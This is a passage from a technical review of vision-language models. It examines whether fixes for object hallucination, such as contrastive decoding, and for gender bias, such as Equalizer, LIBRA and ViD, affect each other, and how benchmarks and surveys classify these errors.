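| | MSCOCO, random objects: accuracy (%) | "Yes" (%) | GQA, adversarial objects: accuracy (%) | "Yes" (%) |
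|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Noisy image alone | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

Adding noise to a picture made the model say "no" more often, although VCD is based on the theory that noise makes it hallucinate more. Subtracting the scores for the noisy picture therefore pushed the answers towards "yes". This raised accuracy on MSCOCO pictures, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and lowered it on pictures from GQA, another image collection, where it already said "yes" too often.

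Yin and colleagues then tried crude alternatives not aimed at hallucination. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised the larger LLaVA-1.5 model's accuracy on the random MSCOCO questions from 86.7% to 90.2%. Changing close decisions to "yes" gave 90.0%, and VCD gave 89.2%.

The plausibility constraint explains many of the gains in studies that choose words by random sampling. One model, asked about an absent cell phone, gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With the usual threshold, the constraint removes any word less than a tenth as probable as the top word. The cutoff here is 9.12%, so "yes" is removed and the answer is always "no". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, gives the same result.

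The constraint appears to account for about 70% of the gain from contrastive decoding in Yin and colleagues' results, although they say it accounts for nearly all of it. Across nine comparisons on GQA, VCD improved on plain sampling by an average of 2.0 points and the constraint alone by 1.4. Some of the remaining gain may come from the shift towards "yes".

In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues tested whether contrastive decoding corrects hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5. They took the POPE questions that the model had answered "yes" and compared how contrastive decoding changed the scores when the object was present and when it was absent. A method that reduces hallucination should make "yes" less likely when the object is absent, but visual contrastive decoding (VCD) pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes", almost as strongly as it pushed the correct ones.

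Bendre and colleagues also tested ICD and self-introspective decoding (SID), which degrades the input by keeping only the least informative image tokens. Adding one constant to the "yes" score for all 9,000 questions gave 86.9% accuracy, better than any of the three methods and 1.4 points above greedy decoding, even though the constant contains no information about any particular image. They chose the best constant using the same questions, which gave it a slight advantage.

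For captions, they compared the share with an absent object under different ways of choosing words:

| | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | InternVL3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

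Greedy decoding was best for all three models. In another control on LLaVA-1.5, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's correction with random noise of a similar size, and the rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. Yin and colleagues had also found that adding VCD to greedy decoding raised hallucination in captions from 21.6% to 25.4%. Together, these results are strong evidence against VCD as a remedy for hallucination, at least on these models.

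### A test of the correction itself

The case against other forms of contrastive decoding is weaker. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that removes both the yes-or-no format and the plausibility constraint. It uses 2,000 MSCOCO pictures, and the model must choose which of five objects is present. In the main version, only one of the five is present, and the wrong options include the absent object most strongly associated with something in the picture.

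For each object, Chen and colleagues measure how much its score with the original image exceeds its score with the degraded input, $\Delta = z - z'$. They then compare the true object $g$ with an absent one $h$:

$$\text{CGM} = \Delta_g - \Delta_h$$

This "contrastive grounding margin" is the amount by which the true object's lead grows when $a = 1$. In the earlier example, $\Delta$ is 1.0 for "woman" and 0.2 for "man", so the margin is 0.8 if the picture shows a woman.

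Chen and colleagues tested VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC, another method that alters the image tokens. The results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model varied widely:

| Method | Pictures where the correction favours the true object (%) | Accuracy with $a = 1$ (%) | Accuracy with $a = 3$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
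| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

VCD favoured the absent objects more often than the true one, and a stronger correction made this worse. This agrees with Yin, Bendre and their colleagues. The results for the other methods qualify the critics' broader claim that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination at all.

The question format probably explains much of the disagreement. A method that raises the scores of all objects pushes the model towards "yes" on POPE, but when the model has to choose between objects, only the differences between the increases matter. In the cases that AvisC corrected, it raised the true object's score by 17.4, the strongest wrong option's by 16.2 and the others' by 14.5. Bendre and colleagues' own data show a similar pattern for SID, which pushed correct "yes" answers up by 3.1 and hallucinated ones by only 1.6. They dismiss this because both numbers are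 positive, but the gap favours correct answers and could be useful once the general push towards "yes" is removed.

The accuracy gains in *CONCOR* may still be inflated. Chen and colleagues call their measure "sampling accuracy", which suggests that the model sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities. If so, any method that shifted probability towards the model's most likely answer could raise accuracy, just as greedy decoding does. The share of pictures where the correction favours the true object does not have this problem.

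SID and AvisC also raised accuracy on the one-object questions for all four models tested, all from 2023, while ICD lowered it for both versions of InstructBLIP. When Bendre and colleagues tested the newer Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, captions written with SID mentioned more absent objects than those written with the plausibility constraint alone. A method that helps a model pick the right object from a list may therefore still fail to improve its captions.

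## Experiments that fix one problem and measure the others

Comparisons across models can't separate a common cause from differences in size, training data and general ability. A better test is to apply a remedy for one fault to a single model and measure the other faults before and after. If hallucination and social bias come from the same reliance on priors, weakening that reliance should reduce both. Few researchers have run such experiments. The earliest, on two kinds of gender bias, showed that a remedy for one can make the other worse.

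### Equalizer and the man in a suit

Equalizer, the training method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2018, targets context-to-gender bias. It adds two penalties to the usual training of a captioning model. One penalty uses a copy of each photograph with the person blanked out. The copy contains no direct evidence of gender, so the method penalises any difference between the total probabilities of female and male words:

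$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \left| P(\text{female words}) - P(\text{male words}) \right|$$

If a skateboard leads the model to give male words a probability of 0.7 and female words 0.1, the penalty is 0.6. The other penalty uses the intact photograph and compares the wrong gender with the right one:

$$L_{\text{visible}} = \frac{P(\text{wrong gender})}{P(\text{right gender}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To keep both penalties low, the model has to judge gender from the person and not from the surroundings.

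In 2023, Hirota and colleagues compared Equalizer with their own method, LIBRA. They used NIC+, an older captioning model with extra training on pictures of men and women. CLIPScore, the last column, uses the CLIP model to rate how well a caption fits its picture.

| | Gender error (%) | LIC | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC+ | 14.6 | 1.4 | 69.9 |
| With Equalizer | 7.8 | 6.8 | 69.9 |
| With LIBRA | 5.1 | 0.4 | 72.7 |

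Equalizer nearly halved the gender errors, but the other words in the captions became much more predictive of gender. For one photograph of a woman, NIC+ produced "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water", while Equalizer produced "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog". Equalizer's caption corrects the gender but adds a bikini and replaces the elephant with a dog. For another photograph, the caption changed from "a man and a woman standing next to each other" to "a man in a suit is holding a laptop".

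This is probably because Equalizer's penalties apply only to gender words. They train the model to attend more to the person but don't limit what else it infers from the person's gender. After the model writes "man", the old association between men and suits still affects the words that follow.

Part of the rise in LIC may also come from how it is measured. Its classifier predicts the person's true gender from the words left after masking. If those words fit the gender the model wrote in, say, 70% of captions, they will usually point to the wrong gender when the model writes the wrong one. At an error rate of 14.6%, they would point to the true gender in 64.2% of captions, and at 7.8% in 66.9%. Correcting gender words can therefore raise LIC even if the link between the gender the model writes and its other words stays the same. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since LIBRA reduced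 gender errors further and LIC fell.

Tang and colleagues, who also trained a captioning model to focus on the person, had already warned that gender accuracy alone is not enough to measure bias.

### LIBRA: training an editor on biased captions

LIBRA leaves the captioning model alone and adds an editor that rewrites its captions. Hirota and colleagues trained the editor on human captions that they had deliberately made worse. They did this in three ways:

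- To imitate context-to-gender bias, they trained a classifier to guess gender from a caption with the gender words masked. Where it guessed wrong, the context resembled that of the other gender, so they swapped the gender word to match. "A man leading a small child on top of a horse" became "A woman leading a small child on top of a horse".
- To imitate gender-to-context bias, they masked 15% of the words, leaving the gender words in place, and had the language model T5 fill the gaps. They kept a new caption only if it made the gender easier to guess. Here, the man's horse became a motorcycle, which MSCOCO captions mention with men about 2.7 times as often as with women.
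- To combine the two, they swapped gender words in captions that T5 had already altered.

The editor then received each biased caption with the photograph and learned to restore the original human caption. During both training and use, a fifth of the words in its input were masked, which forced it to use the image instead of copying the text.

LIBRA lowered LIC for all nine captioning models in the main test and gender errors for seven. These four show the range:

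| Captioning model | Gender error before (%) | After (%) | LIC before | LIC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 23.6 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| UpDn | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| GRIT | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| OSCAR | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

More than half of the improvement in LIC may come simply from rewriting the captions. As a control, Hirota and colleagues trained the same editor on captions with random changes that did not necessarily increase bias. Averaged over the nine models, LIC fell by 1.4 with this editor and by 2.2 with LIBRA. Training on deliberately biased captions mattered more for gender errors, which were lower with LIBRA than with the control for every model.

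However, ENT, a general caption editor not designed to reduce gender bias, raised LIC for five of the nine models. For OSCAR, LIC rose from 2.4 to 5.7 while gender errors fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.8%. The same thing happened with Equalizer, but to a greater degree.

### Why two good captioning models got worse

LIBRA increased gender errors for only two models, OSCAR and GRIT, which had the fewest to begin with. Hirota and colleagues examined OSCAR's results and found that LIBRA often made errors when the picture gave too little evidence of gender. In one photograph, a skateboarder in mid-air is hard to make out. OSCAR's caption used "man", which matches the label, but LIBRA changed it to "girl". In another, OSCAR correctly described two people in a kitchen as women, but LIBRA changed the caption to describe them as men.

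OSCAR probably predicted gender from the skateboard and the kitchen. Such predictions are usually right, as in the hypothetical set of 1,000 skateboarders. LIBRA weakens the link between context and gender, so it loses some of these correct predictions but fixes errors such as OSCAR's description of a woman on a surfboard as a man.

A simpler explanation is that the editor replaces many of the captioning model's gender predictions with its own, which would help only when the captioning model's were less accurate. This seems likely because error rates across the nine models ranged from 3.0% to 23.6% before editing and from 3.9% to 5.7% after.

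Some of the new errors may not be real errors, because the people who wrote the reference captions also guessed gender from context. If the skateboarder's gender isn't clear from the image, the best word is "person". Hirota and colleagues suggest training the editor to use neutral words in such cases, but leave this for later work.

These experiments measured two kinds of gender bias but not object hallucination. CLIPScores rose or barely changed with LIBRA, so a large increase in hallucination is unlikely, but a score for the whole caption can miss a single invented object. CHAIR would be easy to add because the test photographs come from MSCOCO. It would count the dog in Equalizer's caption as a hallucination if there is no dog in the picture, but it would not count the bikini or the suit, which are outside the object categories it checks.

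### Eight remedies on one model

MultiTrust-X, the benchmark that ranked 30 models, also includes a comparison of eight remedies on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues chose two remedies for hallucination, two for deliberate attacks and four for unsafe answers:

- RLAIF-V trains the model on preferences between answers, and VCD is visual contrastive decoding.
- FARECLIP and SimCLIP replace the image encoder with one trained to withstand altered images.
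- VLGuard and SPA-VL retrain the model on safety examples, while ECSO and ETA check for harmful answers and correct them as the model runs.

All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| | Basic truthfulness | Misleading questions | Unfamiliar inputs | Attacks | Stereotypes | Bias and preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.1 | 48.4 | 74.1 | 28.5 | 70.6 | 38.5 |
| **Hallucination** | | | | | | |
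| RLAIF-V | 50.4 | 38.4 | 70.8 | 37.3 | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| VCD | 52.6 | 39.8 | 75.6 | 29.8 | 67.7 | 28.8 |
| **Attacks** | | | | | | |
| FARECLIP | 45.6 | 35.3 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 28.8 |
| SimCLIP | 45.3 | 36.6 | 64.5 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 34.3 |
| **Safety** | | | | | | |
| VLGuard | 48.0 | 38.8 | 75.5 | 34.4 | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| SPA-VL | 48.1 | 40.3 | 73.8 | 29.6 | 83.1 | 72.4 |
| ECSO | 51.9 | 38.4 | 74.1 | 31.0 | 72.6 | 29.5 |
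| ETA | 51.1 | 39.0 | 73.5 | 32.1 | 76.2 | 30.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that remedies aimed at a single problem do not make a model more trustworthy overall, and they say that the hallucination remedies made the model less robust to misleading input. The "misleading questions" column is the closest to a measure of robustness to misleading priors, because it covers false statements in the prompt, visual illusions and factual questions accompanied by a wrong picture. RLAIF-V scores 10 points below the original model in this column, and VCD scores nearly 9 points below it.

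The other six remedies show a similar drop, though, which makes the original model's score look doubtful. The models with the eight remedies score between 35.3 and 40.3, against 48.4 for the original. It would be strange if preference training, a new image encoder and a filter for harmful answers all lowered the score by about the same amount. The original model's scores are identical to its scores in the ranking of 30 models, so they may come from a separate run with different settings.

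The same benchmark's results on visual illusions add to the doubt. ECSO scored 61.2 and ETA 61.4, slightly better than the original model's 60.0. If the three tasks count equally, ECSO's 10-point drop in the overall average means it lost an average of about 16 points on the other two tasks. Large losses on factual questions would be surprising for a method that steps in when it detects a harmful answer.

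Comparing the remedies with each other avoids this problem. The six that do not target hallucination have a median of 38.6 on misleading questions, about the same as the hallucination remedies RLAIF-V and VCD. So there is no good evidence that these two made the model easier or harder to mislead.

The improved encoders raised the score for resisting attacks by more than 46 points but lowered basic truthfulness by almost 9, probably because they pass on less visual detail. Resisting an altered image and describing an ordinary one correctly are evidently different abilities. The stereotype scores hardly changed, although a model with poorer vision might be expected to rely more on stereotypes. Three of the four stereotype tasks depend mainly on text, so these scores are little evidence about stereotypes in captions.

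### Fairness scores and refusals

RLAIF-V improved the fairness score for bias and preference by 13 points and left the score for stereotypes unchanged, while VCD made both scores worse. Taken at face value, this would mean that reducing hallucination can either reduce social bias or increase it.

VCD's result is weak evidence about this because VCD does not reliably reduce hallucination. It did not help LLaVA-1.5's captions in the earlier tests or in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), where 57.6% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, with or without VCD.

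RLAIF-V's gain in fairness may come from refusals, because two of the three tasks behind the bias and preference score reward refusing. RLAIF-V also raised the score for resisting harmful requests from 37 to 56 and the score for not leaking private information from 27 to 65, which suggests that the trained model refuses more often in general.

Refusals have the clearest effect in the safety methods. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of LLaVA-1.5 on 2,000 examples from VLGuard, most of them refusals, and another on 2,000 examples from SPA-VL, which contain fewer refusals. In a task that asks which of several pictured options the model prefers, the VLGuard version scored 100 and the SPA-VL version 4.2. That difference alone would change the bias and preference score by 32 points if its three tasks count equally. The VLGuard version also tended to begin with "I'm sorry" when asked only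 whether something in a picture was risky.

Refusal training does not have to make a model less truthful. Zhang and colleagues added written reasoning to the VLGuard examples and mixed in 10,000 general examples. The resulting model scored 54.5 on basic truthfulness, close to the original model's 54.1, and its two fairness scores were still 80.2 and 67.2.

One of the bias and preference tasks is closer to the usual meaning of social bias. As Zhang and colleagues describe it in the original benchmark, the model judges from photographs whether people are competent for a job, and a statistical test checks whether its judgements vary with characteristics such as gender and age. The comparison of remedies reports only the average of this task and the two that reward refusals, so it can't show whether a hallucination remedy made the model treat men and women more equally.

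### ViD: a gender remedy scored on absent objects

ViD approaches the question from the other side. Zhao and colleagues designed it to reduce gender bias and then tested it on POPE. It changes the attention inside the language model, using a mask $M$ to control which connections between tokens are open:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

Here $QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$ measures how relevant each token is to each other token, and $V$ holds the information they pass on. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. A mask entry of 0 leaves a connection unchanged, and an entry of $-\infty$ sets its weight to zero.

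Zhao and colleagues compared five masks on 5,000 pictures. Coverage is the share of outputs that name a gender at all.

| Connections the mask favours | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|
| Image tokens with each other | 9.3 |
| Words with each other | 4.9 |
| From image to words | 95.8 |
| From words to image | 0.2 |
| Both directions between image and words | 90.4 |

ViD uses the mask that lets information flow from the image to the words but not back. This is meant to let visual evidence influence the wording while keeping stereotypes in the language from altering how the model represents the image.

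It is unclear how much of ViD's effect comes from this restriction. In LLaVA, the image tokens come before the question and each token can receive information only from earlier ones, so the image tokens can't use the question even without ViD. ViD also has strength settings for the early, middle and late layers, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 in the tests. These settings may produce much of the effect, but Zhao and colleagues give no formula that connects them to a mask whose entries are only 0 or $-\infty$.

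On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.1% with ViD. That small change hides two larger ones. Recall, the share of present objects that the model confirms, fell from 82.3% to 75.8%, while precision rose from 82.8% to 88.7%. Since half of the questions are about absent objects, the published figures also give the rate of false "yes" answers:

$$\text{False "yes" rate} = 1 - (2 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{recall})$$

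| Model | False "yes" before (%) | After (%) | Missed objects before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 17.1 | 9.7 | 17.7 | 24.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 22.1 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Shikra | 20.1 | 23.9 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

For LLaVA, a remedy for gender bias cut object hallucination on this test by more than 40%, as would be expected if the two problems had a common cause. But LLaVA also became more likely to answer "no" in general. In a set of 3,000 questions, it would give 111 fewer false "yes" answers and 98 fewer correct "yes" answers. For the other two models, hallucination increased.

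Remedies designed for hallucination can also make models miss more real objects. *CAST* (2026), which uses the model's attention during captioning to guide its later answers, reduced LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" answers on 3,000 POPE questions about popular objects from 274 to 120, but increased the number of missed objects from 140 to 223. CAST avoided nearly two false objects for each additional real one it missed, while ViD's ratio was close to one to one. ViD was tested on the harder adversarial questions, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable.

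### Rival methods that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues also ran six earlier gender-bias remedies on POPE, and some scored no better than chance. These scores alone do not establish that reducing gender bias destroys a model's ability to recognise objects.

Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to incompatible output formats. With a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2021 for image search, LLaVA answered a question about a teddy bear with a row of 1s. Its accuracy fell to 54.7%. With a prompting method by Howard and colleagues, InstructBLIP had an accuracy of 50.0% and a recall of zero, meaning that none of its answers was scored as a correct "yes".

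They describe another case as a real loss of ability. With a method by Seth and colleagues, the models often gave clear answers that contradicted the picture. LLaVA had 100% recall and 50.0% accuracy, the same as a model that always answers "yes".

The methods that kept the answer format intact are more informative. On LLaVA, three of them left accuracy between 81.6% and 82.6%, close to the original 82.6%. Howard and colleagues' method lowered accuracy to 75.0% and raised the false "yes" rate from 17% to 43%, although the model also confirmed more of the objects that were present. These results don't support a general rule that less gender bias means either more or less object hallucination.

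### How much gender bias ViD removes

ViD's results on gender bias are hard to interpret because the formula and the main results table use opposite conventions. The formula gives an output 0 if it names the right gender and 1 if it names the wrong one, and leaves out outputs that name no gender, so a low average should be good. In the table, scores near 1 mean little bias. LLaVA's score on MSCOCO rises from 0.671 to 0.998 with ViD, which under the formula would mean that almost all the outputs that name a gender get it wrong.

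Reversing the scale does not fully solve the problem. With the mask that favours connections from words to image, the model named a gender in only nine of the 5,000 outputs. Its score is 0.9994, which no whole number of right or wrong answers out of nine can give. The published scores must come from some other calculation, so the size of ViD's benefit is uncertain.

A separate table, in which lower scores are better, shows a smaller improvement. The score for bias linked to occupation fell by 14.7%, from 0.114 to 0.097, and the score for combinations of occupation, skin tone and hair fell by about 10%.

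ViD also made LLaVA mention gender less often, with coverage dropping from 100% to between 91% and 95% on the three sets of photographs. If LLaVA mostly omitted gender where it would have been wrong, its score would improve even if it used the image no better. Shikra's coverage instead rose, from 5% to 44% on one set.

Xiang and colleagues handled this problem better in an experiment with prompts that contain example pictures and captions. Replacing the real photographs with computer-generated ones reduced gender bias, but most models also mentioned gender less often. The researchers therefore measured bias again using only the captions that named a gender. Bias was still lower, so the drop in mentions of gender could not explain the improvement.

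### Combinations that remain untested

Most researchers test their hallucination remedies on hallucination and general ability. Cao and colleagues tested their remedy for language bias on POPE, HallusionBench and the general benchmark MME. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports results on POPE, CHAIR and MME, and *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) adds AMBER and MMBench. None of these tests compares errors between social groups. MultiTrust-X is a rare exception that scores hallucination remedies for fairness. Published studies that break down the effect of such a remedy by gender or skin tone are hard to find.

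A small average loss of recall can hide a larger loss for one group. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, the remedy lowered one model's share of captions with an absent object from 52.8% to 45.6%, but recall also fell from 77.9% to 75.1%. If a third of the pictures showed women and the whole loss of recall fell on those, recall for women would drop by more than 8 points. This could plausibly happen because a model that names fewer objects tends to leave out those it assigns the lowest probability, which depends partly on associations learned in training. It might stop adding nonexistent ties to captions of men but also stop mentioning real ties worn by women, which would improve CHAIR while making recall disparity worse.

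Researchers can test for this using MSCOCO's gender labels. The validation photographs that Hirota and colleagues used include 10,780 with gender labels, and MSCOCO has about twice as many pictures of men as of women. With that many pictures, a researcher could measure the difference in CHAIR-s between pictures of men and pictures of women to within about 2 percentage points, even if half of all captions contained a hallucination. The researcher could also use the same captions to measure gender errors, LIC and recall disparity, before and after the remedy.

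Developers of social-bias remedies, in turn, have not measured hallucination. Xiao and colleagues checked the side effects of Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding on two tests of general ability, MMBench and MMMU. Accuracy on MMBench fell by only 0.9 points on average, but neither test counts invented details in a description. In one of their examples, the original model described a female chief executive in a brown jacket and white shirt. With the new method, the description used fewer stereotyped words, but it changed her clothes to a "pink and white outfit" and added earrings. At least one of the descriptions is almost certainly wrong about the clothes, but the bias scores for this task count stereotyped words and positive sentiment, so they would not detect the error.

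Like Equalizer, ViD strengthens the image's influence on gender words, but Zhao and colleagues measured only whether those words were right. It should also be tested for the side effect found in Equalizer, using LIC or a similar measure to see whether the rest of the caption has become more stereotyped.

Robustness to misleading priors is the least tested of the three. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped the largest Qwen3-VL model answer questions about altered animals and objects, and Xiang and colleagues found that the pictures in such examples also affect gender bias. A researcher could test whether one set of examples, including both five-legged dogs and women on skateboards, reduces both kinds of error, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

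## Research organised by task and by failure mode

How researchers divide the field affects which errors they count, and it partly explains why many of these experiments are missing. Some organise their work by task: captioning, answering questions about images, finding images that match a text (retrieval) or choosing labels (classification). Others organise it by failure mode, with separate benchmarks, measures and surveys for hallucination, social bias and robustness.

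### Shared photographs, separate tests

Early research was mostly organised by task. The two captioning audits of 2018, one on captions that mention objects absent from the image and the other on gender errors, both used MSCOCO. The question-answering dataset VQA v2 also takes its photographs from MSCOCO.

MSCOCO is still common in research on failure modes. Chen and colleagues' survey of hallucination tests lists 27 benchmarks for models that write text about images, 14 of which use MSCOCO at least in part. The same photograph can therefore appear in a hallucination test, a gender audit and a test of language bias. But each team uses its own prompts and scores only the answers it collects, so the results don't show whether a single answer contains several faults.

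*Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) sorts measures of bias by task. It gives four for retrieval, which check, for example, whether a search for "a person is cooking" returns as many men as women. For classification, researchers compare how often a model labels people from different groups as criminals or animals. The list also covers image generation but not visual question answering, which many later bias tests use. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, asks models directly about a pictured person's education, and separately has them describe the person or fill in a form.

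Lee and colleagues list two measures for captioning, the gender error rate and the ratio of female to male captions. Both are based only on gender words, so neither would count another error their survey describes, in which a captioning model wrote "man in a suit and tie" for pictures without a suit or tie.

Gender is also the easiest characteristic to study through captions, because people often write "woman" or "she" but seldom mention skin tone or age. The labels in image datasets are limited too. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* covers only a few classes of gender and race, and attributes this mainly to benchmarks that lack finer labels.

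### What the surveys leave out

Chen and colleagues divide errors about the image into three levels: objects, attributes (such as colour, shape and posture) and scenes (such as relations and events). They have no category for errors about social groups. They say the VHILT benchmark has eight types of hallucination and name three, but not "Gender Anomaly".

VHILT, introduced in *Visual Hallucination* (Rani, Rawte and colleagues, 2024), contains 2,000 outputs from eight models on news photographs. *Visual Hallucination* treats gender anomaly, defined as an inaccurate representation of gender identity, as a type of hallucination. This makes such errors visible, but the paper doesn't compare how often they happen to men and women. Its results therefore can't distinguish a model that only called women men from one that called men women just as often.

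Surveys of robustness describe the problem differently. Yuan (2021), in *Language bias in Visual Question Answering*, reviews ways to stop models from relying on the question instead of the image. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) covers the same kind of work, but defines the problem as poor performance on questions that don't follow the training pattern. It calls the remedies "debiasing methods", although they don't address social bias.

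Other papers define "robustness" differently. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) distorts the images and treats deliberate attacks as a separate line of research. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) adds meaningful distractions to the usual distortions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is closer to the subject of misleading priors because it tests whether models rely on spurious correlations, which are cues that usually accompany an answer but don't justify it.

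The shared vocabulary also causes confusion. Lee and colleagues warn that models pick up social bias before anyone combines text with images, but one of the papers they cite for this is RUBi, which is about models guessing answers from the question alone. Their chapter on social bias also discusses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*, another survey, lists interpretability, bias and robustness as keywords, but not hallucination.

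### The same test under different headings

*A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 benchmarks and places tests of misleading priors under three headings. VQA v2 is under reasoning, HallusionBench is under hallucination, and MM-SpuBench, a test of spurious correlations, is under robustness. Unlike *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*, the survey includes hallucination, but it has no heading for social bias. It places MultiTrust, which has a set of fairness tasks, under safety.

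Papers also classify misleading prompts differently. Li and colleagues count two tests of them as robustness tests. In MultiTrust-X, Zhang and colleagues put misleading questions under truthfulness and reserve robustness for distribution shift and attacks. Of the eight remedies they tried on LLaVA-1.5, the two image encoders trained to withstand attacks scored highest on attacks and lowest on misleading questions. Those encoders could therefore rank as the most or the least robust of the eight, depending on which of the two tests is called robustness.

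CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, shows the same problem with social groups. Sarridis and colleagues use it to test robustness, with gender as a misleading cue for blond hair. Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*, use the same question about blond hair to test fairness. They compare how often a model answers "yes" for each group:

$$\text{Parity ratio} = \frac{\text{lowest share of "yes" answers in any group}}{\text{highest share of "yes" answers in any group}}$$

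Suppose 20% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A model that labels everyone correctly has a worst-group accuracy of 100%, but its parity ratio is only 10%, when the ideal is 100%. A model that randomly answers "yes" for a tenth of each group has a perfect parity ratio but mislabels nine out of ten blond people. Lee and colleagues point out that, in general, a correct model can't satisfy demographic parity when the right answer is related to the group.

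Sasse and colleagues also found that some tests of social bias mostly measure the language prior. They ran each test with and without images. On VL-StereoSet, which offers stereotyped and anti-stereotyped captions, the bias score was already 0.5 to 0.6 without an image, compared with 0.33 for random choice. Adding the image lowered the score by about 5 points for three models and 15 for another. On PATA, a similar test, the models did no better with images than without. Anyone studying language priors would find these results useful, but they appear in the literature on fairness.

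### One caption in three tests

Captioning a photograph of a girl "a young boy riding a skateboard" can count as no error, an ordinary error or a failure on a rare subgroup.

If a caption calls a girl with a skateboard a "boy", CHAIR maps "boy" to "person" and records no hallucination. The gender error rate counts one girl described as male. Worst-group accuracy, applied to the gender word, counts one error in the subgroup of women and girls with skateboards. If that subgroup is small, one caption can change the score a lot.

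The difference matters more over a whole test set. If everything else in the captions is correct, the two models from the earlier example of 1,000 skateboarders get these scores:

| | Combines cue and prior | Follows the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with an absent object (CHAIR-s) | 0% | 0% |
| Gender error rate | 10% | 25% |
| Accuracy on the worst subgroup | 0% | 75% |

Three researchers would score the same 2,000 captions correctly by their own rules and reach different conclusions. A hallucination researcher would see no difference between the models. A researcher using the gender error rate would prefer the model that combines the cue with the prior, and a robustness researcher would prefer the other.

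Broader definitions of hallucination include gender errors. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), annotators mark anything that misdescribes something visible or is more specific than the image supports. Under the second rule, "man" is a hallucination when a rider's gender can't be seen, even if the rider is a man. The gender error rate would count the same caption as correct if the label said "man".

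Rani and colleagues found that some outputs fitted two or more of their categories, which confused the human annotators. They decided to give each output only one label. If a caption turned a girl into a boy and also added a dog, a single label would hide one of the errors.

### What recent papers measure

Recent papers often narrow the problem of hallucination or divide it in a new way. *Tone Matters* (2026) asks models for details that are missing or illegible, and counts a refusal as a correct response. *HALP* (2026) tries to predict hallucinations from a model's activations before the model generates any text, and reports results for errors about objects, attributes and relationships. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) examines cases in which a model accepts a true statement about a picture but also accepts a false one that is culturally plausible.

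The table covers 15 papers from 2024 to 2026. "Misleading priors" includes misleading prompts and cues but not blurred images or attacks. The last column shows whether a paper compares results between groups of people or between languages.

| Paper | Hallucination | Social bias | Misleading priors | Task | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Captioning, questions | None |
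| Hirota and colleagues, *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* | Yes | Yes | No | Captioning | Gender, for bias only |
| Sasse and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Choosing labels and captions | Gender, race, age and others |
| Huang and colleagues, *VisBias* | No | Yes | No | Questions, description, forms | Gender, race |
| *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw* | No | Yes | No | Multiple choice | Gender, race |
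| *Escaping the SpuriVerse* | No | No | Yes | Questions | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiTrust-X | Yes | Yes | Yes | 32 tasks of several kinds | Some, for stereotypes |
| *Tone Matters* | Yes | No | No | Requests for missing details | None |
| *Once Correct, Still Wrong* | Yes | No | Partly | True and false statements | Languages and dialects |
| *VLM-RobustBench* | No | No | No | Questions on distorted images | None |
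| *HALP* | Yes | No | No | Questions | None |
| *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* | No | No | Partly | Questions that need reasoning | None |
| Sarridis and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | Classification | Gender with hair colour |
| *Hearsay* | Yes | Yes | No | Diagnosis without an image | Demographic details in text |
| Atabuzzaman and Thomas | Yes | Yes | Partly | Captioning, questions, faces | Gender and race, for faces only |

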